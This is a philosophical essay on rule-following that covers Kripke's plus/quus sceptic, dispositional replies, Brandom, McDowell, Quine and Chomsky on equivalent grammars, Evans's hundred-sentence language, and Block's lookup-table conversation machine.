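Winch also wanted to show that *all* meaningful behaviour, and with it everything specifically human, is rule-governed. Callahan quotes the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who replied by asking whether there is a wrong way of going for a walk. Williamson made the same kind of objection about smoking his pipe, looking for a lost sock and switching on his reading lamp. If he is told that he follows rules in doing these things, he thinks it fair to ask which ones.

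Winch had anticipated something like this with his example of a free-thinking anarchist, who rejects the explicit rules that a monk lives by. Winch argued that the anarchist still makes choices and has reasons for them, and that we cannot describe such choices without the notion of a rule. Fairhurst, drawing on Williamson, replies that this would at most show something about anarchists. Winch also moved from describing someone's conduct in terms of rules to saying that the person follows them, which is the same mistake as with Dostoyevsky.

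Pettit (2000) offers a better defence in *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science*. He argues that people act on concepts, and that concepts can be applied rightly or wrongly. There may be no wrong way to go for a walk, but a man who says he is going for a walk while he lies in bed has misapplied the word. To understand what he is doing when he does go out, we need to know what he counts as a walk. Pettit writes of "rules or proprieties", which is looser than "rules" alone and lets him argue this without stating a rule for going for a walk.

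This seems right, but it applies the rule to the concept of a walk rather than to the walk. The walk can be intentional, and the walker can understand it, without the walk being correct or incorrect. It is then neither rule-following nor blind habit, and Winch had not allowed for behaviour of that kind. In a new preface in 1990 he moderated his claim, and wrote of behaviour that exemplifies rules *or* is analogous in relevant respects to behaviour that does. Callahan thinks this largely removes Winch's objection to Oakeshott. Pettit considers the change unnecessary, because Winch had already shown that people can follow a rule in a purely practical way, without any formula. But people who follow a rule in this way are still following a rule, and MacIntyre's walker doesn't appear to need one.

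### Are there rules for ordinary words?

Pettit's defence relies on concepts having rules, or something like them, and philosophers have doubted even this. Most people associate the rules of language with grammar books, where they can look up the plural of "mouse". But nobody ever learned a rule for calling grass green, and a speaker who calls it green does not seem to consult one.

Ayer accepted that descriptive words have rules. He wrote that there is "a meaning rule of English" by which anyone who observes something green describes it correctly if he calls it green, and he believed there was a similar rule for pain. He even held that knowing what experience one is having means being able to identify it as falling under such a rule. So he could not have answered Winch by saying that the islander only names birds and needs no rules.

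Ayer's meaning rules are peculiar as instructions, though. A person can apply the rule about "green" only if he can already recognise green things, and if he also knows the English word, the rule teaches him nothing. By contrast, a beginner who has never seen a bishop move can learn from a chess rule that bishops move diagonally. The rule about "green" merely records that some uses of the word are correct. It doesn't explain what a person who uses the word correctly has grasped, and Ayer's islander has to have grasped it without a teacher.

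## Does a record of behaviour settle which rule is being followed?

Suppose an observer on Ayer's island has recorded every time the islander used his sign for gulls. If no other seabird has come near the island, and the islander only goes out in the morning, the record fits "gull", "seabird" and "bird seen before noon" equally well. It is hard to say how long the record would have to be to settle which of these the sign means, but for rules about numbers one can prove that no finite record is enough.

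### Four odd numbers

A teacher finds 1, 3, 5, 7 on a pupil's page and wants to know which rule the pupil is using. The obvious candidate is 2*n* − 1, where *n* is the position of a term in the series. It gives 9 and 11 next. Another candidate is

2*n* − 1 + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4).

At the first term, *n* − 1 is zero, so the whole product is zero and the formula gives 1. The product is also zero at the second, third and fourth terms, because a different bracket is zero at each. At the fifth term none of the brackets is zero. The product is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, so the formula gives 9 + 24 = 33. At the sixth term it gives 11 + 120 = 131.

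If the pupil writes 9 next, the teacher can rule out this formula. But adding (*n* − 5) as a further bracket gives a formula the teacher can't rule out, since it agrees with 2*n* − 1 for five terms and departs from it at the sixth. A product of a thousand brackets would do the same for a record of a thousand terms. Whatever number the pupil writes next, some formula fits it. For example, dividing the original product by 24 makes the fifth term 10, and dividing it by −3 makes the fifth term 1.

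Teachers don't worry about this because they assume the pupil is using the simpler formula, which is sensible and nearly always right. But a formula's simplicity doesn't make it the one the pupil is using. Someone could give a pupil the longer formula, and her first four terms would also be 1, 3, 5, 7. An observer who thought she was writing out the odd numbers would be mistaken, even though that was the best explanation of what he had seen.

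An observer also cannot identify the rule by adding that the pupil must do the *same* thing each time, because the observer must already know the rule to know which sense of "same" matters. Wittgenstein imagined someone who writes out the series 2*x* − 1 and wonders whether he is doing the same thing or something different at every step. He compared this with a person who promises every day, "Tomorrow I'll come to see you". She makes the same promise each day in one sense, but she promises a different visit each time.

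Winch used the same four numbers for a game at a blackboard. A writes 1, 3, 5, 7 and asks B to continue, and B writes 9, 11, 13, 15. A says this is wrong. His own continuation repeats 1, 3, 5, 7 before going on to 9, 11, 13, 15, which it also gives twice. This is a perfectly good series too. B tries to continue this series, but A rejects his suggestion again, because A's rule is to write something other than what B suggests. Winch thought that after enough rounds B could justifiably say that A wasn't following a mathematical rule at all, even though some formula would fit everything A had written.

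B discovers this by seeing that what A writes depends on what B has just proposed, not from the numbers themselves. A student who came in later and copied down the final series would look for a formula and find one. B has a better record than the student, but it is still finite, and A might accept the next suggestion.

Wittgenstein's pupil, who writes 1004 after 1000 when told to add 2, is harder to dismiss than A because he isn't playing a trick. Wittgenstein compared him to a person who naturally reacts to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip to the wrist. The teacher may insist that he meant the pupil to write 1002. Wittgenstein asked whether the teacher had also meant him to write 1868 after 1866, 100036 after 100034, and so on without end. The teacher answers that he meant the pupil always to write the next number but one, and that all those steps follow from this. But he and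 the pupil disagree about what follows from it at each step, and the teacher, too, has only ever written a finite number of terms.

### Kripke's sceptic

Kripke turned this into a question that people can ask about themselves. As Verheggen sets it out in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, we are to imagine someone who has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. Call her Alice. Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then asks why she is so sure that this fits what she meant by "plus" in the past. Perhaps she meant *quus*, which works as follows:

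*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57;

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

If she was following quus, she should have answered 5. Her past answers fit quus just as well as plus. *Brief overview of key parts and key notions in Kripke's book* points out that this is so whether or not she knows it. Most adults have added numbers larger than 57, but everyone has added only finitely many pairs, so the sceptic can always replace 57 with a number the person has never reached.

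The sceptic grants that 68 plus 57 is 125 as Alice now uses "plus", because they need a common language to argue in. He asks only about her earlier usage. He claims that no fact about Alice ever made it true that she meant plus, so even with a perfect memory she would have no such fact to recall. As Weir explains in *Wittgenstein on Rule Following*, Kripke warned against taking this for a problem about knowledge.

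Alice may reply that she learned a general method, not a list of answers. To add 68 and 57, she counts out a heap of 68 marbles and a heap of 57, pushes them together and counts the lot. The sceptic then asks the same question about "count". Perhaps she used to mean a procedure that gives the same result as counting for small heaps, but gives 5 whenever one of the original heaps had 57 marbles or more. Any rule she offers for interpreting "count" will also contain words, and the sceptic can ask the same question about those.

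Kripke called the sceptical conclusion "insane and intolerable" and didn't put it forward as his own view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* notes that he offered the whole argument as Wittgenstein's "as it struck Kripke". On his reading, Wittgenstein accepts that no fact makes it true that Alice means addition, but explains why we may still say she does by appealing to a community's practice of judging its members.

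### What Alice would have said

Alice can give the better reply that, even before anyone asked her about 68 + 57, she was disposed to answer 125, whereas a person who meant quus would have been disposed to answer 5. This kind of reply explains meaning in terms of dispositions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* lists it as one of the two most widely discussed direct answers to Kripke.

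Kripke objected that Alice's dispositions are finite too. If she reads one digit a second, she would need more than three hundred years to read a number of ten billion digits, so she has no disposition to give the sum of two such numbers. A function that agrees with addition for every pair of numbers Alice could add in a lifetime, and gives 5 for all other pairs, therefore fits her dispositions as well as addition does.

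He also objected that people are disposed to make mistakes, and that a disposition is the wrong kind of fact in any case. *The Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (2025), an online essay, points out that even if we could establish that Alice would always have answered 125, this would not show that she *should* have. The point is easier to see with someone who is reliably wrong than with Alice, who is disposed to give the right answer.

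### Adding badly, or doing something else well?

The essay's example is Johnson, an adult who never lost the childhood habit of forgetting to carry. To add 68 and 57, he adds 8 and 7, gets 15, writes down the 5 and forgets the 1. He then adds 6 and 5 to get 11, so his answer is 115. For two-digit numbers, Johnson's answers fit a precise function, which one could call carryless addition. It gives the ordinary sum when the units add up to less than 10, and 10 less than the ordinary sum otherwise. His answer of 115 is wrong if he is adding but right if he is doing carryless addition, in which case he has probably never made a mistake of this kind.

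According to *The Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, Johnson means addition and does it badly. Part of the evidence is that he answers general questions about addition correctly, such as whether it is associative, meaning that the grouping of the numbers doesn't affect the sum. This is the right sort of evidence but a poor example, because adding two-digit numbers without carrying is associative too. By Johnson's method 15, 26 and 37 come to 68 however he groups them, though their real sum is 78. A better question would be what one more than 19 is. If he says 20, his answer conflicts with his written method, which gives 10 for 19 + 1.

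Another test is to give Johnson some coins to count. Suppose he writes 115 for a pile of 68 and a pile of 57, then counts them all and gets 125. If he checks his sum for a mistake, or recounts because he suspects that he miscounted, he is treating the two results as answers to the same question, so he was trying to add. If he is content with both numbers, and explains that the written one was never meant to give the number of coins, he may well have been computing something else. Two men could write 115 all their lives and differ only in how they respond to the two results.

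The sceptic will reply that looking for a mistake is just another of Johnson's dispositions. He is disposed to write 115 and disposed to cross it out after counting the coins, and the sceptic sees no reason why the second disposition should correct the first. Wittgenstein remarked that there is no sharp line between a random mistake and a systematic one. A pupil who once forgets to carry has plainly slipped, but the more regularly he fails to carry, the more tempting it is to say that he has learned a different method.

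### Ideal conditions

Philosophers who want to explain meaning by dispositions usually answer that only the dispositions a person would show in ideal conditions count. On this view, Alice means plus if she would give the sum of any two numbers, provided that she lived long enough, had enough paper and never got tired. *Solving Kripke/Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Paradox* (2002), a dissertation, defends an account of this general kind and draws on earlier ones by Jerry Fodor, Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and others.

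Kripke doubted that anyone knows what Alice would do if her brain were big enough to hold ten billion digits, since she might go mad. Fodor replied that scientists idealise in the same way. The ideal gas law describes a gas whose molecules take up no space, and physicists can use it without knowing everything else that would be true of a world containing such a gas. This seems a fair answer to the worry about very large numbers, because in both cases we can extrapolate from a trend. Real gases behave more like the ideal one as the pressure falls, and Alice's answers presumably get closer to the true sums the more time and paper she has.

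Johnson, however, would write 115 even more reliably if he were well rested and had a sharp pencil and all afternoon. The ideal conditions would bring him to 125 only if they included something like a teacher who corrects him. That teacher would have to be able to add, since one with Johnson's own habit would mark 115 as right. We could instead stipulate that he makes no mistakes, but then a "mistake" has to mean an answer other than the sum. Either way, we have used the rule to choose the conditions that were supposed to show which rule he was following.

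A defender of dispositions might try to describe the conditions without mentioning addition. Johnson would check each result by every method he accepts, and revise until they all agree. If he trusts his counting more than his written sums, he will end up at 125. This is probably the best version of the proposal, and it uses the same reactions that made us think he was adding. But the result still depends on which method he trusts. A man who trusted his written method above everything would decide that he had miscounted the coins, however often he counted them. It is less clear that this man is adding badly, and the proposal may be right not to count him as adding.

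### Redescribing the odd one out

The American philosopher Robert Brandom generalised the difficulty in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He was criticising the view that a norm is simply a regularity, and that to break the norm is to depart from the regularity. Brandom objected that any series of actions shows many regularities, and that the deviant action will conform to some of them. The pupil who writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 11 departs from "add 2 each time" but conforms to "add 2 as far as 8, and then add 3". Similarly, in a group, if every driver in a town stops at the red light except a man who drives through it on Tuesday, he breaks the regularity that all drivers stop, but not the regularity that all drivers stop apart from him on Tuesday. Nothing in the record shows that he should have kept to the first regularity.

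*Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) uses the usual name for this, the gerrymandering objection, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to get the result one wants. Adding dispositions makes the regularity more robust, since it then covers what drivers would have done on other days. But the regularity still doesn't determine when someone *violates* the norm.

On Brandom's own account, a practice contains a norm when people punish departures from it. This helps narrow down the possible rules. If the other drivers sound their horns at the man on Tuesday, they pick out his action as the odd one, which the bare record didn't do. But their hooting forms a record too, and it may fit "hoot at people who ignore the light" and "hoot at yellow cars" equally well. They could also hoot at someone who had done nothing wrong. Brandom accepted this, and held that sanctions can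 themselves be applied correctly or incorrectly. He therefore gave up trying to derive norms from behaviour described without them.

This is a problem for a theory of what norms are, but it needn't trouble a policeman at the junction, who knows which regularity matters because he knows the law. Someone who didn't know the law would have to guess, and would usually guess right.

### McDowell on interpretation

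John McDowell thought that Kripke's sceptic relies on a mistaken picture of understanding. His evidence is the second paragraph of section 201 of the *Investigations*. In the first paragraph, Wittgenstein states the paradox that if anything a person does can be made out to fit a rule, the rule cannot determine what he should do. In the second, he says that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding. According to Weir, McDowell objects that Kripke took Wittgenstein to accept the paradox and overlooked the paragraph where he rejects it.

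The misunderstanding is to think that a person always understands a rule by interpreting it. Suppose a walker can understand a signpost only by interpreting it as "go the way the finger points". He could also read those words in more than one way, since somebody might take a finger to point towards the wrist. So he needs a second interpretation to fix the first, and a third to fix the second. If understanding always works this way, either the interpretations never settle how to follow the signpost, which is the paradox, or there must be a last interpretation that cannot be interpreted further, which McDowell thought was a myth.

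Wittgenstein therefore rejected the assumption that leads to the choice. He wrote that there is a way of grasping a rule which is *not* an interpretation, and which shows itself in what we call following the rule and going against it in particular cases. He wanted to use "interpretation" only for replacing one expression of a rule with another. On this view, Alice adds because she was trained to, without picking plus from a list that also contains quus. Wittgenstein replied similarly to someone who says that the start of a series can always be read in different ways. He said that a doubt may have been possible in some circumstances, but it doesn't follow that he did doubt, or even that he could have.

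Weir thinks this criticism of Kripke is essentially correct, though he believes McDowell reached it by misreading Wittgenstein in other ways. Kripke's sceptic may still be dissatisfied, because he asked for a fact that makes it true that Alice means plus, and the answer seems to be that she means plus. McDowell would say that some facts can't be explained in other terms, and that we shouldn't expect to explain this one in terms that leave meaning out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of position non-reductionism, and it is the other of the two most discussed direct answers.

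On McDowell's view, someone watching Alice can say "she's adding" as a plain description of what he sees. But if he insists on starting from the ink marks and inferring from them that she is adding, neither McDowell nor Brandom offers a method for doing so.

### The signs of a slip

Wittgenstein thought that observers could learn something about people's rules from their behaviour. In section 54 he described a game that people learn by watching others play, without spoken instruction or a list of rules. An observer can still read the rules off the play, as if they were a law of nature that the players obeyed. Wittgenstein said that the observer can also tell mistakes from correct play, because there are characteristic signs of mistakes in the players' behaviour. His example was someone correcting a slip of the tongue, which we could recognise even if we didn't know her language.

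We might notice that she stops in the middle of a word, goes back and says nearly the same thing again with one sound changed. We can tell from this that she has withdrawn something, which we couldn't tell from a bare transcript of her sounds, but we still don't know which rule of her language she broke. The same kind of evidence is useful in chess. Suppose that in the thirtieth game an observer watches, a player puts his bishop down just off its diagonal, mutters "sorry" and moves it again. A record of the positions alone would include a bishop leaving its diagonal. Because the observer heard the apology, he has a reason to strike that position from the record before he looks for the rule.

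He could strike out the wrong moves, though, because in a friendly game a player may also mutter and take back a legal move when he notices that it loses his queen. Taking back a move that would have helped him is better evidence of a slip. If he returns the bishop to its diagonal although the stray square would have won him the game, he isn't just regretting a bad move. Johnson's case raises the opposite problem. He shows no sign of a slip when he writes 115 because he hasn't noticed one, so the absence of such signs doesn't prove that someone has done what he was trying to do.

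An observer can also look at what people consult when they disagree. Wittgenstein imagined a simple language in which people describe coloured squares with letters, "R" for red and "B" for black, and asked what would make it a mistake to say "R" at a black square. They might settle disputes with a chart that pairs letters with colours. If a speaker looks at the chart and changes his "R" to "B", the observer learns something about which standard the speaker accepts that no one could learn from a list of squares and letters.

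### When there seems to be no rule to find

Observers find no rule in two of the examples mentioned earlier: the people in section 207 whose speech has no regular connection with what they do, and the man in section 237 who keeps changing the opening of his compasses as he follows a line. Yet both examples include some evidence for a rule. Gagging the people confuses them, so their sounds must make a difference to what they do. The man keeps his eye on the original line as if it determined how he should move. Wittgenstein found that both cases lacked regularity.

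If every finite series of numbers fits some formula, then some formula also relates the man's opening of the compasses to his position along the line. So by "regularity" Wittgenstein can't have meant merely that a formula exists, or everything would be regular. He says that we can't *learn* the man's way of following the line from him. In section 232 he uses the same idea to distinguish following a rule from following an inspiration. Someone who waits at each point for an inner voice to tell him where to draw has no technique he could teach. At most he could teach another person to listen for such a voice, and then he couldn't demand that the other person draw the same line. Winch's B seems to be relying on this idea too when he refuses to call A's series mathematical. B knows that a formula exists, but A has given him no way of continuing the series that he could learn.

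But failing to learn a rule is rather weak evidence that there isn't one. A clerk encoding a message in a good cipher writes what looks like gibberish, and a spy may watch him for a year without finding a pattern. Yet the clerk is carefully following a rule, and a colleague who has learned the same technique can read the message. For all the onlookers know, the man with the compasses could be like the clerk. They would have reason to change their minds if a second person, given the same original line, drew the same line from it as he did.

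What observers can learn also depends on what comes naturally to them. Wittgenstein wrote that shared human behaviour is the "system of reference" by which we interpret an unknown language. Explorers who naturally looked from fingertip to wrist when someone pointed would misread every pointing gesture, and they might find the local people's behaviour baffling however many gestures they recorded.

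### Three observers of one pupil

Suppose that, just before the pupil writes 1004, three people are trying to find out which rule he is following. The first has only his pages up to 1000. She can rule out "add 3" and every other rule that conflicts with those pages, and she would be sensible to guess "add 2". But she cannot distinguish this pupil from his classmates, whose pages look the same.

The second knows every number that the pupil would write in reply to any order. He can tell the pupil from his classmates because he knows that the pupil will write 1004. But, as with Johnson, he still can't tell whether the pupil has understood the order as his classmates have and is bound to go wrong at 1000, or has understood it differently and will carry it out perfectly.

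The third observer is in the room when the teacher protests. If the pupil groans, crosses out 1004 and says that he lost his place, he was probably trying to add 2 all along. If he points to the page and says that he did go on in the same way, as Wittgenstein's pupil does, he has probably understood the order differently. She can't be certain in either case, because he might groan to please the teacher or defend his answer out of stubbornness. She also relies on recognising the groan as that of someone who has noticed his own mistake, and Kripke's sceptic would ask what makes it that kind of groan. She can't answer him by describing only sounds and pencil strokes. But she has the kind of reason people ordinarily have for thinking that someone has made a slip, and she can get more by asking the pupil to show her how he got from 1000 to 1004.

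## Can two systems with the same outputs be told apart by further tests?

Tests will eventually distinguish the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 from his classmates, because his numbers differ from theirs. But two pupils could write the same numbers in reply to every possible order and still work them out by different methods. Even a complete list of their answers couldn't distinguish them. The American philosopher W. V. Quine raised a problem of this kind about grammar.

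### Fitting and guiding

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two schools in Denmark that teach English from different grammars, one an old-fashioned system that draws on Latin and the other a streamlined system by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The two are *extensionally equivalent*, meaning that exactly the same strings of words are English sentences under both, and all the boys end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* what every boy says, meaning that they describe it truly, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it. For Quine, guiding is a matter of cause and effect, and a rule guides someone only if he knows the rule and can state it.

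Both grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers, but neither guides them, apart from a few rules they remember from school. These speakers obey the grammars only in the sense that a falling stone obeys the law of falling bodies. Quine's "guiding" is therefore narrower than "following a rule" as Winch and Ryle understood it. Ryle's boy, who learned chess by watching and protests at illegal moves, can't state the rules, so on Quine's definition they don't guide him.

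The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers placed native speakers in an intermediate position. They thought speakers have one system of rules implicitly in mind, so a different system that yields the same sentences would be the wrong account of them. Quine accepted that speakers must have some systematic way of building sentences, since nobody could have learned each sentence separately. But he doubted that anyone had made clear what it means for speakers to unconsciously favour one system over an equivalent one.

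One grammar might divide "John ate fish" into "John ate" and "fish", and another into "John" and "ate fish". Quine saw no use in asking speakers which is right, because linguists don't understand the question until they have a test for it. He wanted evidence from other things speakers are disposed to do, such as the inferences they accept. English speakers infer from "John ate fish and Mary did too" that Mary ate fish, which suggests that they treat "ate fish" as a unit. But they also accept "John caught, and Mary cooked, the fish", where "John caught" looks like a unit. A linguist would have to weigh many such cases and decide what makes one count for more than another.

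### Chomsky's reply

Chomsky denied that this problem was special to linguistics. Any body of data fits more than one theory, in physics too, and scientists respond by looking for other kinds of data. Chomsky (2007), in *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine*, wrote that speakers' judgments about sentences are significant evidence but not the only kind. More might come from how children acquire language, from aphasia (the loss of language through brain damage), from neuroscience or biochemistry, "in fact any source". The Danish boys, for example, may sound alike when they leave school, but they probably made different mistakes while learning.

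Chomsky also distinguished two senses in which a grammar can generate a sentence. It *weakly* generates a string of words and *strongly* generates a structured expression, in which the words are grouped in a particular way. Both grammars of "John ate fish" weakly generate the same string, but they strongly generate different structures. Chomsky held that only the structures matter for human language, because only they connect with thought. If so, the two grammars do not have the same output in the sense that interested him. But Quine could still ask how we know which structure a speaker's mind assigns to the sentence.

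Quine and Chomsky were closer than this suggests. Quine conceded that an inquiry could convince him that one of two equivalent grammars was implicit in speakers' minds, if somebody clarified the criteria. Chomsky saw no need to settle the criteria before collecting the evidence. Slezak (2007) calls Quine's complaint the most persistent objection to the claim that grammars are psychologically real. He finds the same complaint in Stephen Stich, John Searle and Michael Devitt, and thinks Devitt merely repeats it. King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered Quine. King disagrees, and argues that Devitt's approach can accept Quine's criticisms without ruining generative grammar.

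### A language with a hundred sentences

In 1981 the Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans described a language small enough to show what such evidence might look like. It has ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on). Every sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. The name *a* stands for John and *b* for Harry, while *F* means "is bald" and *G* means "is happy". *Fa* is therefore true if and only if John is bald.

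Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, compares two theories of this language. The list theory has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one whole sentence. The word theory has 21 axioms. Ten specify what the names stand for, ten specify what the predicates are true of, and the last specifies that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate is true of the thing its name stands for. The axioms "*a* stands for John" and "*F* is true of bald things", together with this last axiom, imply that *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald.

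Both theories assign the same meanings to all 100 sentences, so even if a teacher quizzed a speaker on every sentence, the answers would fit both theories equally well. The teacher's record would be complete, unlike that of someone watching a pupil write out an endless series.

Evans thought the word theory might still be the right one for a particular speaker. He proposed that it is right if the speaker has twenty underlying states, one for each word. Two of these states help explain his reaction to any given sentence, and each state helps explain his reactions to ten sentences. Someone who had memorised the language as a list would have 100 separate states instead.

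Evans suggested looking at how speakers learn sentences and how they lose them. Suppose we teach two people only ten sentences, *Fa*, *Gb*, *Hc* and so on, which together contain every word once. One of them stores whole sentences, so he now understands ten. If the other has worked out what each word contributes, she understands all 100, including *Ga*, which she has never heard. Suppose he then memorises the other 90, so that both know all 100. If a stroke made her forget that *a* stands for John, we would expect her to lose all ten sentences about John at once and keep those about Harry, whereas a stroke might make him lose only *Fa*.

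We can also test revision by telling both people that *Fa* now means that John is bearded, and then asking them about *Fb*. She will probably take it to mean that Harry is bearded. He has changed one item on his list and has no reason to think the others have changed.

None of these results would be conclusive. The man who memorised all 100 sentences could lose the ten about John together in a stroke if his brain happened to store them side by side. He could also go through his list and change every sentence containing *F*, but he would then be treating *F* as a separate word, which someone with a mere list does not do. If a speaker learns, forgets and revises word by word, a defender of the list theory needs a new ad hoc explanation for each result. This seems to be the sort of evidence that Quine asked for, because the two people have the same dispositions to respond to the sentences they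 both know, but those dispositions change in different ways.

### Twenty states and twenty-one axioms

Wright agreed that such data would be highly significant, but he asked what they would be evidence for. Someone could keep the list theory and add the causal hypothesis that a single state of the brain is involved whenever the speaker understands a sentence containing *a*. This hypothesis explains why she would lose ten sentences together, without any claim about what *a* stands for. Wright therefore thought the data gave no reason to prefer a theory whose axioms are about meaning.

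He also noticed that Evans gave the speaker twenty states for the word theory's twenty-one axioms, with none for the axiom about combining words. Evans had defined tacit knowledge of *a* as a disposition to judge sentences containing it correctly, provided that one also has tacit knowledge of the predicate. Anyone with the twenty dispositions can therefore already combine the words, so there is no further state for the last axiom to describe. Yet without this axiom the theory doesn't yield the meaning of any sentence. Wright concluded that Evans had not given a satisfactory account of how the axioms relate to the speaker.

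Evans denied that speakers *believe* the axioms, and he explained why with the example of a rat that avoids a food after being sickened by it. We might casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous. But a person with this belief could act on it in different ways, depending on what else he believes and wants. He might keep the food away from his family, slip it into an enemy's tea, or take small daily doses to build up resistance. The rat's state only makes it avoid the food. Evans thought that a speaker's state for *a* resembled the rat's, because it only helps her understand sentences containing *a*.

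Wright preferred to compare speakers with homing pigeons. To explain how a pigeon gets home, a theorist might write a program that works out which way the bird should fly from what it can sense in a strange place. The theorist could do this without experiments, and scientists could then investigate whether pigeons embody such a program. Nobody would suppose that the pigeon *knows* the program or intends to carry it out. Wright thought that a theory of meaning might describe speakers in the same way, without assuming a separate state for each axiom, though he admitted that philosophers still had to clarify what it is to "embody" information.

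His objection was about theories of meaning, but it applies to rules in general. If the tests show that a speaker has one state for each word, we know something about what causes her to understand *Ga*, but not that she follows a rule for using *a*.

### A million sums

Arithmetic gives a larger example than Evans's language. Suppose engineers build two machines to add any two whole numbers from 0 to 999. One uses a *lookup table*, a stored list of questions with their answers. It needs an entry for each of the 1000 × 1000 pairs, or 1,000,000 entries. The other machine stores only a procedure for carrying and the sums of single digits, which take 10 × 10 = 100 entries. To add 68 and 57, it looks up 8 + 7 and finds 15, so it writes 5 and carries 1. It looks up 6 + 5, adds the 1 to get 12, and writes 12 in front of the 5.

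The two machines give the same million answers, but they go wrong in different ways. If a technician changes the large table's entry for 68 + 57 from 125 to 124, that machine gets only that sum wrong. If he changes the small table's entry for 8 + 7 from 15 to 14, the other machine also answers 124, but it now gives 140 for 80 + 70 as well, because it uses the same entry for the tens column. In all, it gets 29,701 sums wrong, all with an 8 above a 7 in some column. It still gives the right answer for 57 + 68, because there it looks up 7 + 8. If the technician disables the carrying, it gets nearly 700,000 sums wrong.

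Someone could disguise the difference by altering the same 29,701 answers in the large table, but he would have to make another set of alterations for each new fault in the small one. The machines also differ in what they need to handle numbers up to 9999. The large table needs 100 million entries, whereas the other machine can reuse its 100 entries and its carrying procedure in a fourth column.

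We can be fairly sure that a person who adds three-digit numbers has not memorised the sums, because memorising them at one a minute for eight hours a day would take nearly six years. A teacher who finds that a pupil's sums go wrong wherever an 8 stands above a 7 has good evidence about how the pupil adds, even if the pupil has never described his method.

### A machine with every reply in store

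In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block applied the idea of a lookup table to conversation to argue against the view that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. Two people could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, so a very large team could in principle write down all those in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team might decide what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at each point. A machine then stores these conversations. Each time the interrogator types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything the two have typed so far and prints the next line.

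Block claimed that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun and included it. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Even if the man's games are brilliant, they give us no reason to think he is brilliant. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

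The example also shows a limit of Evans's tests. Suppose the interrogator types that from now on "gull" will mean a teapot, and then asks whether gulls can fly. The machine replies sensibly, because the programmers foresaw this conversation and every other. It will pass any test of learning or revision that fits into an hour's typing. To expose it, someone would have to open it up and, for example, delete one of Aunt Bertha's replies about her late husband. The machine would then have a gap at one point in one conversation, but would talk about him as fluently as ever in the rest. If Aunt Bertha herself forgot who her husband was, the loss would show whenever anybody mentioned him.

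Nobody will ever build Block's machine, because its table of conversations would be too large. If the interrogator had only a thousand possible remarks to choose from at each turn, his first ten turns would allow 10³⁰ different sequences. So in practice, someone who can chat sensibly for an hour about anything is not reading from such a table. Block's argument doesn't depend on the machine being practical, because he wanted to know what intelligence is, not how to recognise it. The argument is less useful to someone who only wants to know whether a stranger on the telephone is intelligent.

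Block accepted that intelligent beings might work in different ways. He imagined Martians who trade with us, contribute to our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martians process information quite differently from humans. Block thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide that the Martians had never been intelligent. He argued only that at least one kind of process, the kind in his machine, cannot produce intelligent behaviour. He admitted that he couldn't say exactly what the machine lacks, beyond a certain richness that may have to do with learning and solving problems.

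### Mechanisms and rules

Finding out whether a system uses a procedure or a lookup table doesn't settle whether it is following a rule. A pocket calculator can carry digits without any grasp of what counts as right. It acts in accord with the rules of addition, and the procedure inside it explains why. A clerk who can't add, on the other hand, may look up his answers in a printed book of a million sums. To add 68 and 57, he puts his finger on the row for 68, moves it to the column for 57 and copies out 125. If he notices that his finger has slipped to the row for 69, he goes back. He is following a rule for using the book, though not the rule for carrying, much like people who consult a chart to settle what to call a coloured square.

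The tests can therefore show which mechanism a pupil, a calculator or a trained neural network uses, but they don't settle whether using that mechanism amounts to following a rule. By Quine's definition, a rule guides a person only if it affects what the person does and the person knows the rule. The pattern of errors after someone changes the entry for 8 + 7 is evidence about the first condition, because it shows that the machine's answers depend on its digit table. It doesn't directly show whether anyone knows the rule.

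Philosophers disagree about what the second part requires, even for ordinary speakers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* explains that speakers can be credited with knowing facts about particular sentences, such as that "Mary had a little lamb" is ambiguous, or with knowing a whole theory of their language. Waights Hickman distinguishes knowledge that speakers can use in their reasoning, even if they can't put it into words, from tacit states that belong to some mechanism inside them. Ryle's chess player seems to have the first kind of knowledge. He has no formula for how bishops move, but he protests when his opponent moves one along a row because that isn't how they move.

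Suppose a girl has learned that 8 + 7 is 14 and answers 124 when we ask her for 68 + 57. She makes the same mistakes as the damaged machine, so we have good evidence that she adds column by column. But even a perfect match between her mistakes and the machine's wouldn't show whether she treats her method as something that can be wrong. For that we would need a test like Johnson's coins, which shows what she does when her sum differs from her count.

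## Can a rule be followed only once?

The tests described so far all compare one performance with another. Johnson adds two numbers and then counts the coins, and the girl who thinks that 8 + 7 is 14 gets many related sums wrong. If a person did only one sum in her life and nothing else of the kind, we would have nothing to compare it with. Wittgenstein seems to have thought that in some such cases there would be no rule to find, though the lack of comparison might only make it hard to find out which rule she was following.

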